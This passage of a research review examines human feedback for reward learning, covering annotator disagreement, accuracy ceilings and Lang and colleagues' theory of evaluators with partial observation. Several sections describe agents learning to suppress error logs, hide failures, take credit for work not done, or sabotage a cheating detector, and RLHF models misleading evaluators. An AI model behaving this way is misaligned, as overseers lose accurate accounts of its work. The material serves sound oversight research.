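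Both datasets consist of ratings, but most reward models learn from choices between two outputs. If someone rates two answers 60 and 40 on Monday and 80 and 60 on Tuesday, both ratings have risen by 20 points but the preference is the same. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Annotators also agreed with each other more when they compared items than when they rated them.

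Repeated comparisons show that choices are unstable too, though there is much less evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again after three days in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The form also offered "about the same", so some people may have switched to a tie rather than reversed their choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when comparing good answers to difficult questions.

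People can be quite stable on other tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning was only 0.445. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that these annotators had stable standards that differed from person to person.

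### A ceiling from five designers

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) published an accuracy ceiling with their data, which few dataset makers do. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four AI image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony, producing 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

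Their first ceiling is the average share of votes on the winning side:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

A predictor that gives one answer per pair can match a randomly chosen vote from these panels at most 74.1% of the time. This limit is one minus the Bayes error of 0.259, which is estimated from the raw vote shares, and it is exact for the recorded votes.

For designers in general, the 74.1% figure is too high because of the small-sample bias described earlier. If five designers voted by tossing coins, the estimated ceiling would be 68.75% instead of 50%. (Zhu and colleagues mistakenly give 62.5% as the value for random votes.) The vote splits also imply that two designers agree on only 57.6% of pairs. By the inequality used in the table above, the ceiling for a new designer's vote is then between 57.6% and 69.5%, which is below 74.1%.

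Zhu and colleagues describe 0.741 as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. On a 3–2 pair, a designer on the larger side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, while a designer on the smaller side faces a 3–1 majority the other way. If ties count as half, average accuracy on such a pair is 0.3 rather than 0.6, and overall accuracy falls to about 60%. *HREF* (2024), which collected four judgements of each answer to an instruction, reports a leave-one-out agreement rate of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

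Their second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the rest. This formula also fails when the labels are coin tosses. Five tosses split 5–0 or 4–1 on 37.5% of pairs, so the formula again gives 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.6875.

Zhu and colleagues also use the votes to argue that designers don't form camps, because the panel's majority preferences seldom formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles appeared for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. This is evidence against random voting, but two stable camps could easily have produced the same result. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite ranking, the majority follows the three and there is no cycle.

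### How much of an error is irreducible?

Inoshita's conclusion that at least about 33% of a classifier's error on the GoEmotions texts is irreducible comes from a much more careful calculation. One ingredient is entropy, which measures how widely the labels for a text are spread. It is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same emotion and 1 bit if people split evenly between two. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts the entropy H of a text's labels into a minimum error rate e for any predictor, when there are K possible labels:

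H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With two labels, the last term disappears and the lowest possible e is exactly min(η, 1 − η). With more labels, the bound is loose. If people split evenly between joy and surprise on a list of seven emotions, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of only 15%, although even the best answer would be wrong half the time. Inoshita therefore bases the main estimates on the exact error, which is one minus the share of people who choose the most popular label, and reports Fano bounds alongside them.

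With about three votes per text, estimates of both the entropy and the exact error are too low on average. Inoshita corrects for this by fitting a model to the whole dataset to estimate how common each emotion is and which emotions people tend to confuse. The model combines these patterns with the votes on each text, so three votes for joy count as strong evidence of agreement rather than proof. Because the correction could also be wrong, Inoshita treats the two earlier estimates, from plain averaging and from the small-sample estimator, as the low and high ends of a range.

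The 33% comes from the cautious end of this range. Inoshita estimated the floor from raw votes, subtracted the part that looked like careless labelling, and used half the annotators for the estimate and the other half to score the classifier. The floor was 15.0% and the classifier's error 38.8%, so 38.6% of the error was irreducible. Across other settings and annotator splits, the lowest share was about 34%. Less cautious methods gave shares as high as 103%, which can't be right because a true floor can't exceed the classifier's error.

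The share also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o-mini made more mistakes on the same texts, so the same floor made up less of its error, and its cautious share was 28.5%. On two similar datasets, the cautious share was about 41% for judging offensiveness and 36% for judging irony.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

To remove careless labels from the estimate, Inoshita assumes that each annotator sometimes ignores the text and picks a label at random or according to how common it is. A model can estimate how often each person does this because annotators label many texts and most texts have several labels. On average, it attributed about 26% of irony labels and 15% of offensiveness labels to this kind of noise. But such a model may treat an unusual but consistent sense of irony as carelessness, and it will treat a misreading that many people share as real ambiguity.

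A more direct check is to include questions with a known answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave them the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for their disagreements about other pairs. Such checks can't show which labels are mistakes, though.

The VariErr project asked annotators to label whether one sentence follows from another and to explain their labels. In a second round, the annotators judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. If an annotator no longer accepts their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If two annotators chose different labels and both explanations make sense, the sentence probably allows both readings. This takes far more work than a vote, but it gives researchers a reason for each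 label that they can check.

Annotators can also defend a label they chose because they misunderstood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each annotator may answer consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the misunderstanding, but interviews about how they understood the instructions could.

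### Everyone saw the same material

In each of these repeated-vote studies, all the annotators of an item saw the same material. The annotators for *HREF*, for example, saw two model answers but not the human-written answer to the same instruction. Repeating a question, adding annotators or asking for explanations can show how people use this material differently, but not what they would think if they had seen more.

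Suppose two answers each cite a study in support of a medical claim, and one of the studies doesn't exist. If nobody looks it up, five annotators may all prefer the answer with the invented study because it is clearer. A week later, they may choose it again and sincerely defend the choice by saying it cites good evidence. They would also pass any test of carelessness that relied on the text alone. Discussion would help only if one of them knew the study was fake. A researcher could measure the effect of the missing information by having some annotators check the citations while others only read the answers, then comparing the two groups' choices on the same pairs.

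## The view that evaluators' partial information leaves the target undetermined

An evaluator who reads only an agent's log has to guess what the agent actually did. Lang and colleagues proved that two very different targets can lead such an evaluator to make exactly the same choices, so a developer may be unable to tell the targets apart even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of how the evaluator guesses. The proof concerns a single evaluator whose values never change, so this ambiguity doesn't depend on disagreement between people. The result also provides a test that a developer could in principle run before collecting any labels.

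### When evaluators see everything

The argument starts from a result about evaluators who watch everything an AI does. An episode is one complete run of a task, and its return is the total value, under the target, of everything that happens in it. Suppose the evaluator's choices between episodes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns in place of scores and β set to 1 (researchers call such choices Boltzmann-rational). Each choice probability then determines the difference between two returns. By comparing every episode with one reference episode, a developer could work out all the returns, apart from a constant added to each. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so with unlimited choices the developer could identify the best policy.

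Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what such choices leave undetermined. The choices don't determine how an episode's return is divided among its steps. A developer could give an agent 3 points for boiling a kettle and subtract them at the next step, whatever that step is, without changing any episode's total. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as a problem only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in use, so by their standard this ambiguity is harmless.

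They also stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the randomness in people's choices. An evaluator who always picked the better episode would give a developer less information. Suppose a website can be down, slow or fast. This evaluator would make the same choices whether these outcomes were worth 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. But an agent might be able to trade a slow site for an even chance of a fast one or an outage. That gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it if a slow site is worth 1 and refuse it if it is worth 9. Randomness limits how well anyone can predict the labels, but it also lets a developer infer how much better one episode is than another.

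### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues change one assumption by having the evaluator see only an observation, such as a log. The evaluator assigns a probability to each episode that might have produced the observation, then judges the observation by its expected return under these beliefs.

A belief matrix, B, records the probabilities, with one row for each observation and one column for each episode. For a simple version of the backup agent it might look like this:

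| Evaluator sees | Working backup | Hidden failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error log | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let G be the list of true returns, here 1 for a working backup, −4 for a hidden failure and 0 for a visible one. Multiplying B by G gives the expected return of each observation. For the clean log, this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, and for the error log it is 0. The probability that the evaluator prefers observation o to observation o′ is then:

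P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]))

When β is 1, the evaluator picks the clean log about 62% of the time. The theory requires only that each row of beliefs add up to 1. The beliefs don't have to be accurate or follow Bayes' rule.

### What the choices leave open

Suppose a developer knows B and β and has collected unlimited choices. Another list of returns, G̃, is feedback-compatible if it predicts every choice probability correctly. Because the formula gives a different probability for every difference in expected return, G̃ must produce the same differences between observations as G does. The expected returns B·G̃ and B·G can therefore differ only by a constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every return also adds c to every expected return. Once we subtract the constant, whatever difference remains between G̃ and G must vanish when we multiply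 it by B:

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0

The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all such G′. It contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whichever observation the evaluator sees. In the backup example, an error log reveals what happened, so the value of a visible failure can't change. For the clean log, if the value of a working backup changes by x and that of a hidden failure by y, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 0, so y = −9x. The kernel consists of all multiples of (−1, 9, 0). Subtracting one point from the value of a working backup and adding nine to that of a hidden failure leaves every choice probability unchanged.

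| Multiple of (−1, 9, 0) added | Working backup | Hidden failure | Visible failure | Expected return of a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true returns) | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The returns in the bottom row rank a hidden failure highest, although it is the worst outcome. No number of comparisons between logs could rule out those returns. The two targets in the backup example at the start, with returns of (10, 0, 2) and (9, 9, 2), also differ by (−1, 9, 0).

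The result doesn't depend on the figure of 0.9. Lang and colleagues prove that if two of three outcomes look the same and the evaluator considers both possible, returns compatible with the feedback can rank either one highest, whatever its true value. The more the evaluator trusts a clean log, the worse the problem gets. If the evaluator thought 99 clean logs in 100 meant a working backup, a developer could add 99 points to a hidden failure for every point taken from a working backup without changing the feedback. Feedback from a completely certain evaluator would give no information about how bad a hidden failure is.

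Some changes in the kernel may also be impossible because of how the return is calculated. Lang and colleagues assume that the target gives a value to each state the AI passes through, and that the return is the sum of these values, possibly with later ones counting for less. So if one visit to a state adds 3 to the return, a second visit can't add 20. Their matrix Γ converts the values of states into returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of all returns that some assignment of values to states could produce.

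A change to the returns creates real ambiguity only if it belongs to both sets. The theorem is therefore that G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if it equals G + G′ + c, with G′ in:

ker B ∩ im Γ

If this intersection contains only zero, unlimited data on the evaluator's choices determines the returns up to a constant, just as it would if the evaluator had seen everything. In the backup example, each outcome has its own state, so any combination of three returns is possible and the ambiguity is the whole kernel.

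### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. In one task, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It can log errors normally or use a command that suppresses them. The log of a successful installation is the same either way.

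Suppose success with normal logging and success with suppressed errors both have a true return of 11, and an evaluator who sees the success message thinks they are equally likely. Returns of 1 and 21, respectively, have the same average, so they fit the evaluator's choices equally well. No other episode passes through either success state, so the rest of the feedback can't correct the mistake. A developer who modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly might still infer a return of 21 for success with suppressed errors and train the agent to suppress them, and failed installations would then go unreported.

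In the other task, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library for it. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the agent installed both or stopped after Python. But three other episodes have distinctive logs. Suppose they have these returns:

- The agent does nothing: 0.
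- It tries to install NumPy without Python and fails: −1.
- It installs Python, then tries to install NumPy and fails: 0.

Comparing the episodes without Python shows that a failed attempt lowers the return by 1. Python followed by a failed attempt has a return of 0, so Python alone must have a return of 1. If the evaluator thinks both explanations of the short log are equally likely and values it at 3.5, then Python with NumPy must have a return of 6. The developer can therefore recover every return, even though two of the episodes look identical.

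The task's structure removes the ambiguity only if the evaluator's values add up across states. If a failed attempt bothered the evaluator more when Python was already in place, perhaps because the job was nearly finished, the subtraction would give the wrong value for Python alone.

### What ordinary training does with such feedback

Ordinary RLHF has no belief matrix and treats the evaluator's judgement of a log as a judgement of what really happened, so a working backup and a hidden failure both get a return of 0.5. These are also the feedback-compatible returns in the middle row of the backup table. A policy trained on them will hide a failure, because a clean log scores 0.5 and an error log scores 0.

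Lang and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour using two kinds of error. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's expected return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation error is the reverse. For the backup agent, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 4.5 and underestimates a working backup by 0.5. A policy's average errors are these errors averaged over the episodes it produces.

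A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse than the best policy but has a lower average underestimation error. The term "deceptive" doesn't imply that the AI intends to mislead anyone. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on the past week, but the student spends the full hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The adviser learns more about the student's work, but the meeting is less useful.

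They prove that ordinary training produces at least one of these faults if the truly best policies and the ones that look best don't overlap. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that each episode always produces the same observation. The proof needs one equation, which holds for every policy:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The gap between them therefore grows, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in both overestimation and apparent value, while overjustification is a fall in both underestimation and true value. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

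Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the CUDA task, for example, suppose the drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, a logged failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If half of all attempts succeed, the average return is 3.5 with normal logging and 3 with errors suppressed.

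After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers. An evaluator who thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure will judge this log to be worth −2, when the true return is −5. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average. This estimate is 1.5 too high, which more than offsets the true loss of 0.5 from suppressing errors.

Moderate suspicion isn't enough to prevent this. With these values, suppressing errors looks better than logging them unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6 (about 83%). Extreme suspicion causes a different fault, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure, stopping looks terrible. Ordinary training then teaches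 the agent to attempt the CUDA installation with normal logging, which will probably fail but shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which evaluators can't avoid both faults by choosing differently, because no pattern of choices makes ordinary training pick the best action. That action usually works but occasionally misfires and leads to a visibly bad state. Another action always leads to a state that is slightly worse than the best action's usual result but looks the same to evaluators. If evaluators favour this shared appearance, training picks the action that never misfires. If they reject it, training picks the visibly bad state.

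Evaluators' beliefs cause trouble partly because they don't keep up with changes in the policy. Lang and colleagues show that every policy's apparent value would equal its true value if the evaluator knew the exact policy and the environment and reasoned perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that the agent hid every failure, for example, wouldn't take its clean logs as evidence of success.

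### Training with the belief matrix

Lang and colleagues tested whether giving the training procedure the correct belief matrix helps. They simulated an evaluator for the two installation tasks and used the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct episodes. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with the belief matrix built into the formula, then calculated the best policy under each. In the table, a short log is one that mentions only the drivers or only Python:

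| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a short log | Truly best action | Ordinary training | Training with the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Install, suppress errors | Install, suppress errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after drivers | Install, log errors | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Install with default log | Stop after Python | Install with default log |
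| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install with default log | Install with long log | Install with default log |

Ordinary training failed in all four settings. In the NumPy task, the resulting agent either took credit for a library it never installed or produced a long log that the evaluator disliked. Training with the belief matrix found the best action in three settings, but Lang and colleagues attributed its success in the CUDA task to luck, because the feedback still left the returns ambiguous. The theory can explain the other two successes, both in the NumPy task, where it predicts no ambiguity. The experiment confirms the algebra on very small tasks, with beliefs that the researchers supplied. It wasn't designed to test whether anyone could obtain such beliefs from real people.

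When ambiguity remains, using the belief matrix can give worse results than ordinary training. Suppose two actions look the same and are both worth 0, while a third looks different and is worth 1. Ordinary training correctly teaches the agent to take the third. But if the evaluator thinks the lookalikes are equally probable, returns of 5, −5 and 1 also fit the feedback, and a developer who chose these would train the agent to take a worthless action. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that are conservative when several sets of returns fit the data.

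### Checking the kernel before collecting labels

The theorem turns identifiability into something a computer can check. The developer lists the possible episodes and observations, writes down B and Γ, and calculates the rank of Γ and of the product BΓ. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that remain after removing any that are combinations of others. Then:

number of independent directions of ambiguity = rank of Γ − rank of BΓ

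In the backup example, the ranks are 3 and 2, so there is one direction of ambiguity, (−1, 9, 0). If there were none, unlimited feedback would determine the returns up to a constant.

The calculation requires neither labels nor knowledge of the true returns. It also detects ambiguity that the Bayes error misses. Raising β from 1 to 10 would cut the Bayes error for the comparison between a clean log and an error log from 38% to 0.7% but leave the kernel unchanged. The ranks don't show how much damage the ambiguity could do, which also depends on the true returns and on what the policy can do.

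A developer can sometimes predict by counting whether ambiguity will remain. Lang and colleagues prove that if every episode produces a fixed observation and two episodes look the same, the kernel of B contains a nonzero vector. Only the structure of the returns can then remove the ambiguity, as it does in the NumPy task, and even that can't if the rank of Γ is greater than the number of distinct observations.

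An evaluator's imperfect view can still be enough to recover the true difference in value between outcomes. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator sees an indicator light that is right two times in three. With no other evidence, the evaluator judges the two readings to be worth 0 and 1. The noise shrinks the difference from 3 to 1 but doesn't eliminate it, so the developer can multiply by three to recover the true difference.

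The same reasoning shows which extra evidence would help. Suppose some of the backup agent's clean logs also record that the job finished unusually fast, and the evaluator thinks these logs are equally likely to mean a working backup or a hidden failure. Under the true returns of (1, −4, 0), a fast clean log is worth −1.5, so the evaluator prefers it to an error log only 18% of the time. Under the false returns of (0.4, 1.4, 0), it is worth 0.9, and the evaluator would prefer it 71% of the time. Because the two kinds of clean log mix the same outcomes in different proportions, the developer has two equations for the two unknown returns, without the evaluator having to open the backup file. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case in which two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. A developer could use the rank calculation to compare proposed changes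 to a log before paying anyone to read it.

### What the test takes for granted

The test needs a known belief matrix, a finite list of episodes, and one evaluator with fixed values whose choices follow the Boltzmann rule. Each condition is hard to meet outside a small example.

The belief matrix needs a column for every possible episode, and a task with 20 steps and ten possible states at each step can have as many as 10²⁰ episodes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, concede that people don't form beliefs about entire sequences of states and that nobody could write such beliefs down. They propose modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features instead, such as whether the agent finished the job and whether it concealed an error. The return is then a weighted sum of the features, and each observation corresponds to the strengths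 of the features the evaluator believes are present.

This produces a similar theorem with a much smaller matrix. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity, which happens, for example, when the evaluator's beliefs about observations can be combined to reproduce every mix of features possible in the task. Feedback on clean and error logs fails this condition in the backup example, because the evaluator infers the same nine-to-one mix of working backups and hidden failures from every clean log. Someone must still know which features the evaluator cares about, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that no explicit list exists. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and traces how mistakes in the model of the environment lead to mistaken beliefs and then to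 errors in the learned reward.

Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models don't transfer to the open-ended work of language-model agents. They cite an earlier experiment in which a language model, asked to build a detector for cheating by AI systems, could write a plausible one that deliberately overlooked subtle cheating. To fill in the belief matrix for that task, a developer would have to list the ways a convincing detector might be sabotaged and estimate how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. This objection applies to the test and to training with the belief matrix, but it doesn't weaken the argument that ordinary training rewards agents for looking good.

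*RLHS* (2025) separates partial observation from the problem of people mispredicting the later consequences of what they see. A customer might know everything a shopping assistant did and still be wrong about whether the product will suit them. The distinction matters in practice because showing evaluators more of the AI's work wouldn't fix a bad prediction. Mathematically, though, the two problems are similar, because if an episode includes what happens after the conversation, a prediction about the future is also a belief about an unseen part of the episode.

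Lang and colleagues describe the Boltzmann rule as an optimistic assumption and expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those in their model. They defend assuming a single evaluator by pointing to projects in which people judge outputs against a shared written standard. When people's values differ, the developer faces the difficulties of both hidden preferences and hidden events.

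Differences in belief, however, could help identify the returns. Suppose two evaluators both assign the true returns of (1, −4, 0), but one trusts nine clean logs in ten and the other only five in ten. The trusting evaluator prefers a clean log to an error log 62% of the time and the wary one 18% of the time. As with the fast and slow backups, this gives two equations that together determine both unknown returns. The developer would need to know who gave each label and how far each person trusts the logs. Without that information, the two evaluators would seem to have opposing values.

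## Does disagreement rise where evaluators lack information?

Disagreement sometimes rises where evaluators lack information, but not reliably. Evaluators who know they can't judge something tend to guess, and their guesses differ. But those who don't realise they lack information can all agree on the wrong answer. High disagreement may therefore indicate missing information, but low disagreement is not evidence that evaluators had enough.

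### Two quantities that vary separately

In the three-outcome backup example, evaluators who read only the log value a clean log 0.5 higher than one showing an error. Raising β from 1 to 10 reduces the Bayes error for that comparison from 38% to 0.7% but does not change the target ambiguity.

We can also hold the Bayes error fixed and change the ambiguity. Suppose evaluators open the backup file as well. They now see that a working backup is worth 1 more than a reported failure, so if β is half as large, they choose between the two with the same probabilities as before. But they can also recognise hidden failures and compare them with the other outcomes. If the developer knows β, they can infer from enough of these comparisons that a hidden failure is worth −4.

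| What evaluators see | β | Bayes error, working backup against reported failure | Value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 1 | 38% | Unsettled |
| Log only | 10 | 0.7% | Unsettled |
| Log and backup file | 0.5 | 38% | Settled |
| Log and backup file | 5 | 0.7% | Settled |

All four combinations are possible, so the Bayes error alone can't show whether the target is settled. The two might still be correlated in real data if evaluators usually hesitate when they are missing something important.

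### Hard because close, hard because hidden

The best theoretical case for expecting them to go together comes from Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. It starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more. Some differences between outputs are obvious, while others take a long time to find. Xing therefore lets β vary from pair to pair and adds a default, which is any habit that favours one output whatever its value, such as choosing the longer answer:

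log odds of choosing A over B = default + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here "value" means what the evaluator would conclude after taking in everything relevant. The theory motivates this formula but doesn't strictly imply it.

Suppose two tax answers are both correct, but one is slightly better organised. The value gap is 0.1 and evaluators see it clearly, so β is 1. In a second pair, one answer has a serious mistake deep in a long calculation. The value gap is 1, but few evaluators follow the calculation, so β is 0.1. If there is no default, the log odds are 0.1 in both cases, and 52.5% of evaluators choose the better answer. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small differences in value.

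If β is 0 and there is no default, the labels are coin flips. The Bayes error is 50%, the highest possible, and collecting more labels wouldn't help because they contain no information about value. When β is small, each label contains a little information, in proportion to β². Suppose two answers differ in value by 1, and either is equally likely to be the better one. A single label then gives about 0.16 bits of information about which is better when β is 1, but only 0.0018 bits when β is 0.1.

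This affects how many labels a developer needs. Let δ be the size of the value gap and α the acceptable chance of picking the wrong answer. Xing proves that the number of labels n must satisfy:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 324 when β is 0.1. A simple majority vote would need 11 and about 1,080. Either way, one attentive judgement is as informative as roughly a hundred inattentive ones. The standard advice is to collect more labels on evenly split pairs, where each label is most informative under the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who follows this advice could therefore spend much of the budget on the pairs where labels are least informative.

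### What choices alone can't separate

If developers knew β for each pair, they could correct for it. But Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. Suppose 70% of evaluators choose answer A, which makes the log odds 0.85. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| | Value of A minus value of B | β | Default in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is a little better, and evaluators can see it | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
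| A is far better, but the difference is hard to see | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse, but it is longer and evaluators like length | −1 | 1 | 1.85 |

More labels would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise but wouldn't favour any of the explanations. The same is true for a whole dataset, because whatever values and attention levels a developer assumes, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choices exactly. If the developer rules out defaults, the majority's choice is the better output in every pair, but the size of each difference remains unknown. If β is also the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the values up to a common scale.

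The formula also implies that a hidden difference leads to an even split only if nothing else sways the evaluators. In the backup example, they are swayed by a clean log, which they prefer to an error log even when it hides a failure and the true difference in value is −4. In Xing's terms, attention to the true difference is zero, so the default alone determines their preference. If the AI's output creates a false impression, we should expect evaluators to agree, and to agree more firmly the more convincing the impression is.

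### A test for uneven attention

Nobody can recover attention from choices, but uneven attention can affect them in a detectable way. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have values of 2, 1 and 0. If β is the same for every pair, the log odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C equal those of choosing A over C. The log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A therefore sum to zero. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if every such cycle sums to zero.

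Now suppose C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, perhaps because A is written in a similar style. The log odds might be 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. The total round the cycle is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores fits all three. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will give scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because it wins so heavily against C, even though a majority preferred the better answer in every comparison.

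Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing removed ties and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic share, the part of the variation in log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and 0.8% of them had a share at least as high as that of the real votes (p = 0.008).

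This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. Xing points out that pooling votes over different prompts and people can also create cycles. If three equally large groups of careful readers rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all the readers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The result is also somewhat fragile, since counting each tie as half a win for each side raises p to 0.06. When Xing split the votes by subject, the excess was largest for coding, where answers are hard to check, but there was none for mathematics, where answers are often hard to check too. The misfit is also small, since using the best-fitting scores instead of the true log odds loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote.

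Passing the cycle test wouldn't be reassuring either. A consistent preference for a familiar format adds a fixed bonus to each answer that uses it, so the totals still come to zero. The totals would also come to zero for the backup logs, because evaluators assign each log one expected value and compare those values, even though the value of a hidden failure remains unknown.

### Reading and response times

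Xing suggests recording how long each choice takes, because response times contain information that choices lack. In an earlier perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. According to Xing's analysis, a choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. β also varied between people by a factor of six.

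Slow choices may help identify differences that people struggle to see. They are less likely to reveal a flaw that nobody suspects, because someone who thinks the choice is easy has no reason to slow down.

Agreement also varies with how annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared chatbot responses on a screen that blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer. The resulting dataset has 1,000 pairs with three annotators each. Annotators agreed more when they had reread a response, and less when they had taken a long time or moved back and forth between sections. These are correlations, and nobody knows which response was better, so the data can't show whether rereading made people more accurate.

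Annotators were also more likely to skip the later parts of responses, even though the prompt and both responses together averaged only about 360 words. So partial observation can occur even when the whole output is on the screen. If all three annotators skip the last paragraph, a mistake in it won't cause them to disagree.

### People who could not check everything

Testing whether errors come with disagreement requires tasks where the truth is known but evaluators can't easily see it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are small by today's standards. They compared outputs from before and after RLHF under the same time limits. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program.

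After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted far more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For incorrect programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the reading task, evaluators were also more often completely confident in wrong answers.

These percentages don't show whether evaluators agreed. A rate of 65% could mean that everyone accepted the same 65% of wrong answers, or that 65% of people accepted each one. For the programs, Wen and colleagues report that evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. So evaluators must have shared many of their mistakes, probably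 because the same programs looked right to everyone. Evaluators typically wrote a few simple tests, and after RLHF the faulty programs often passed all of them.

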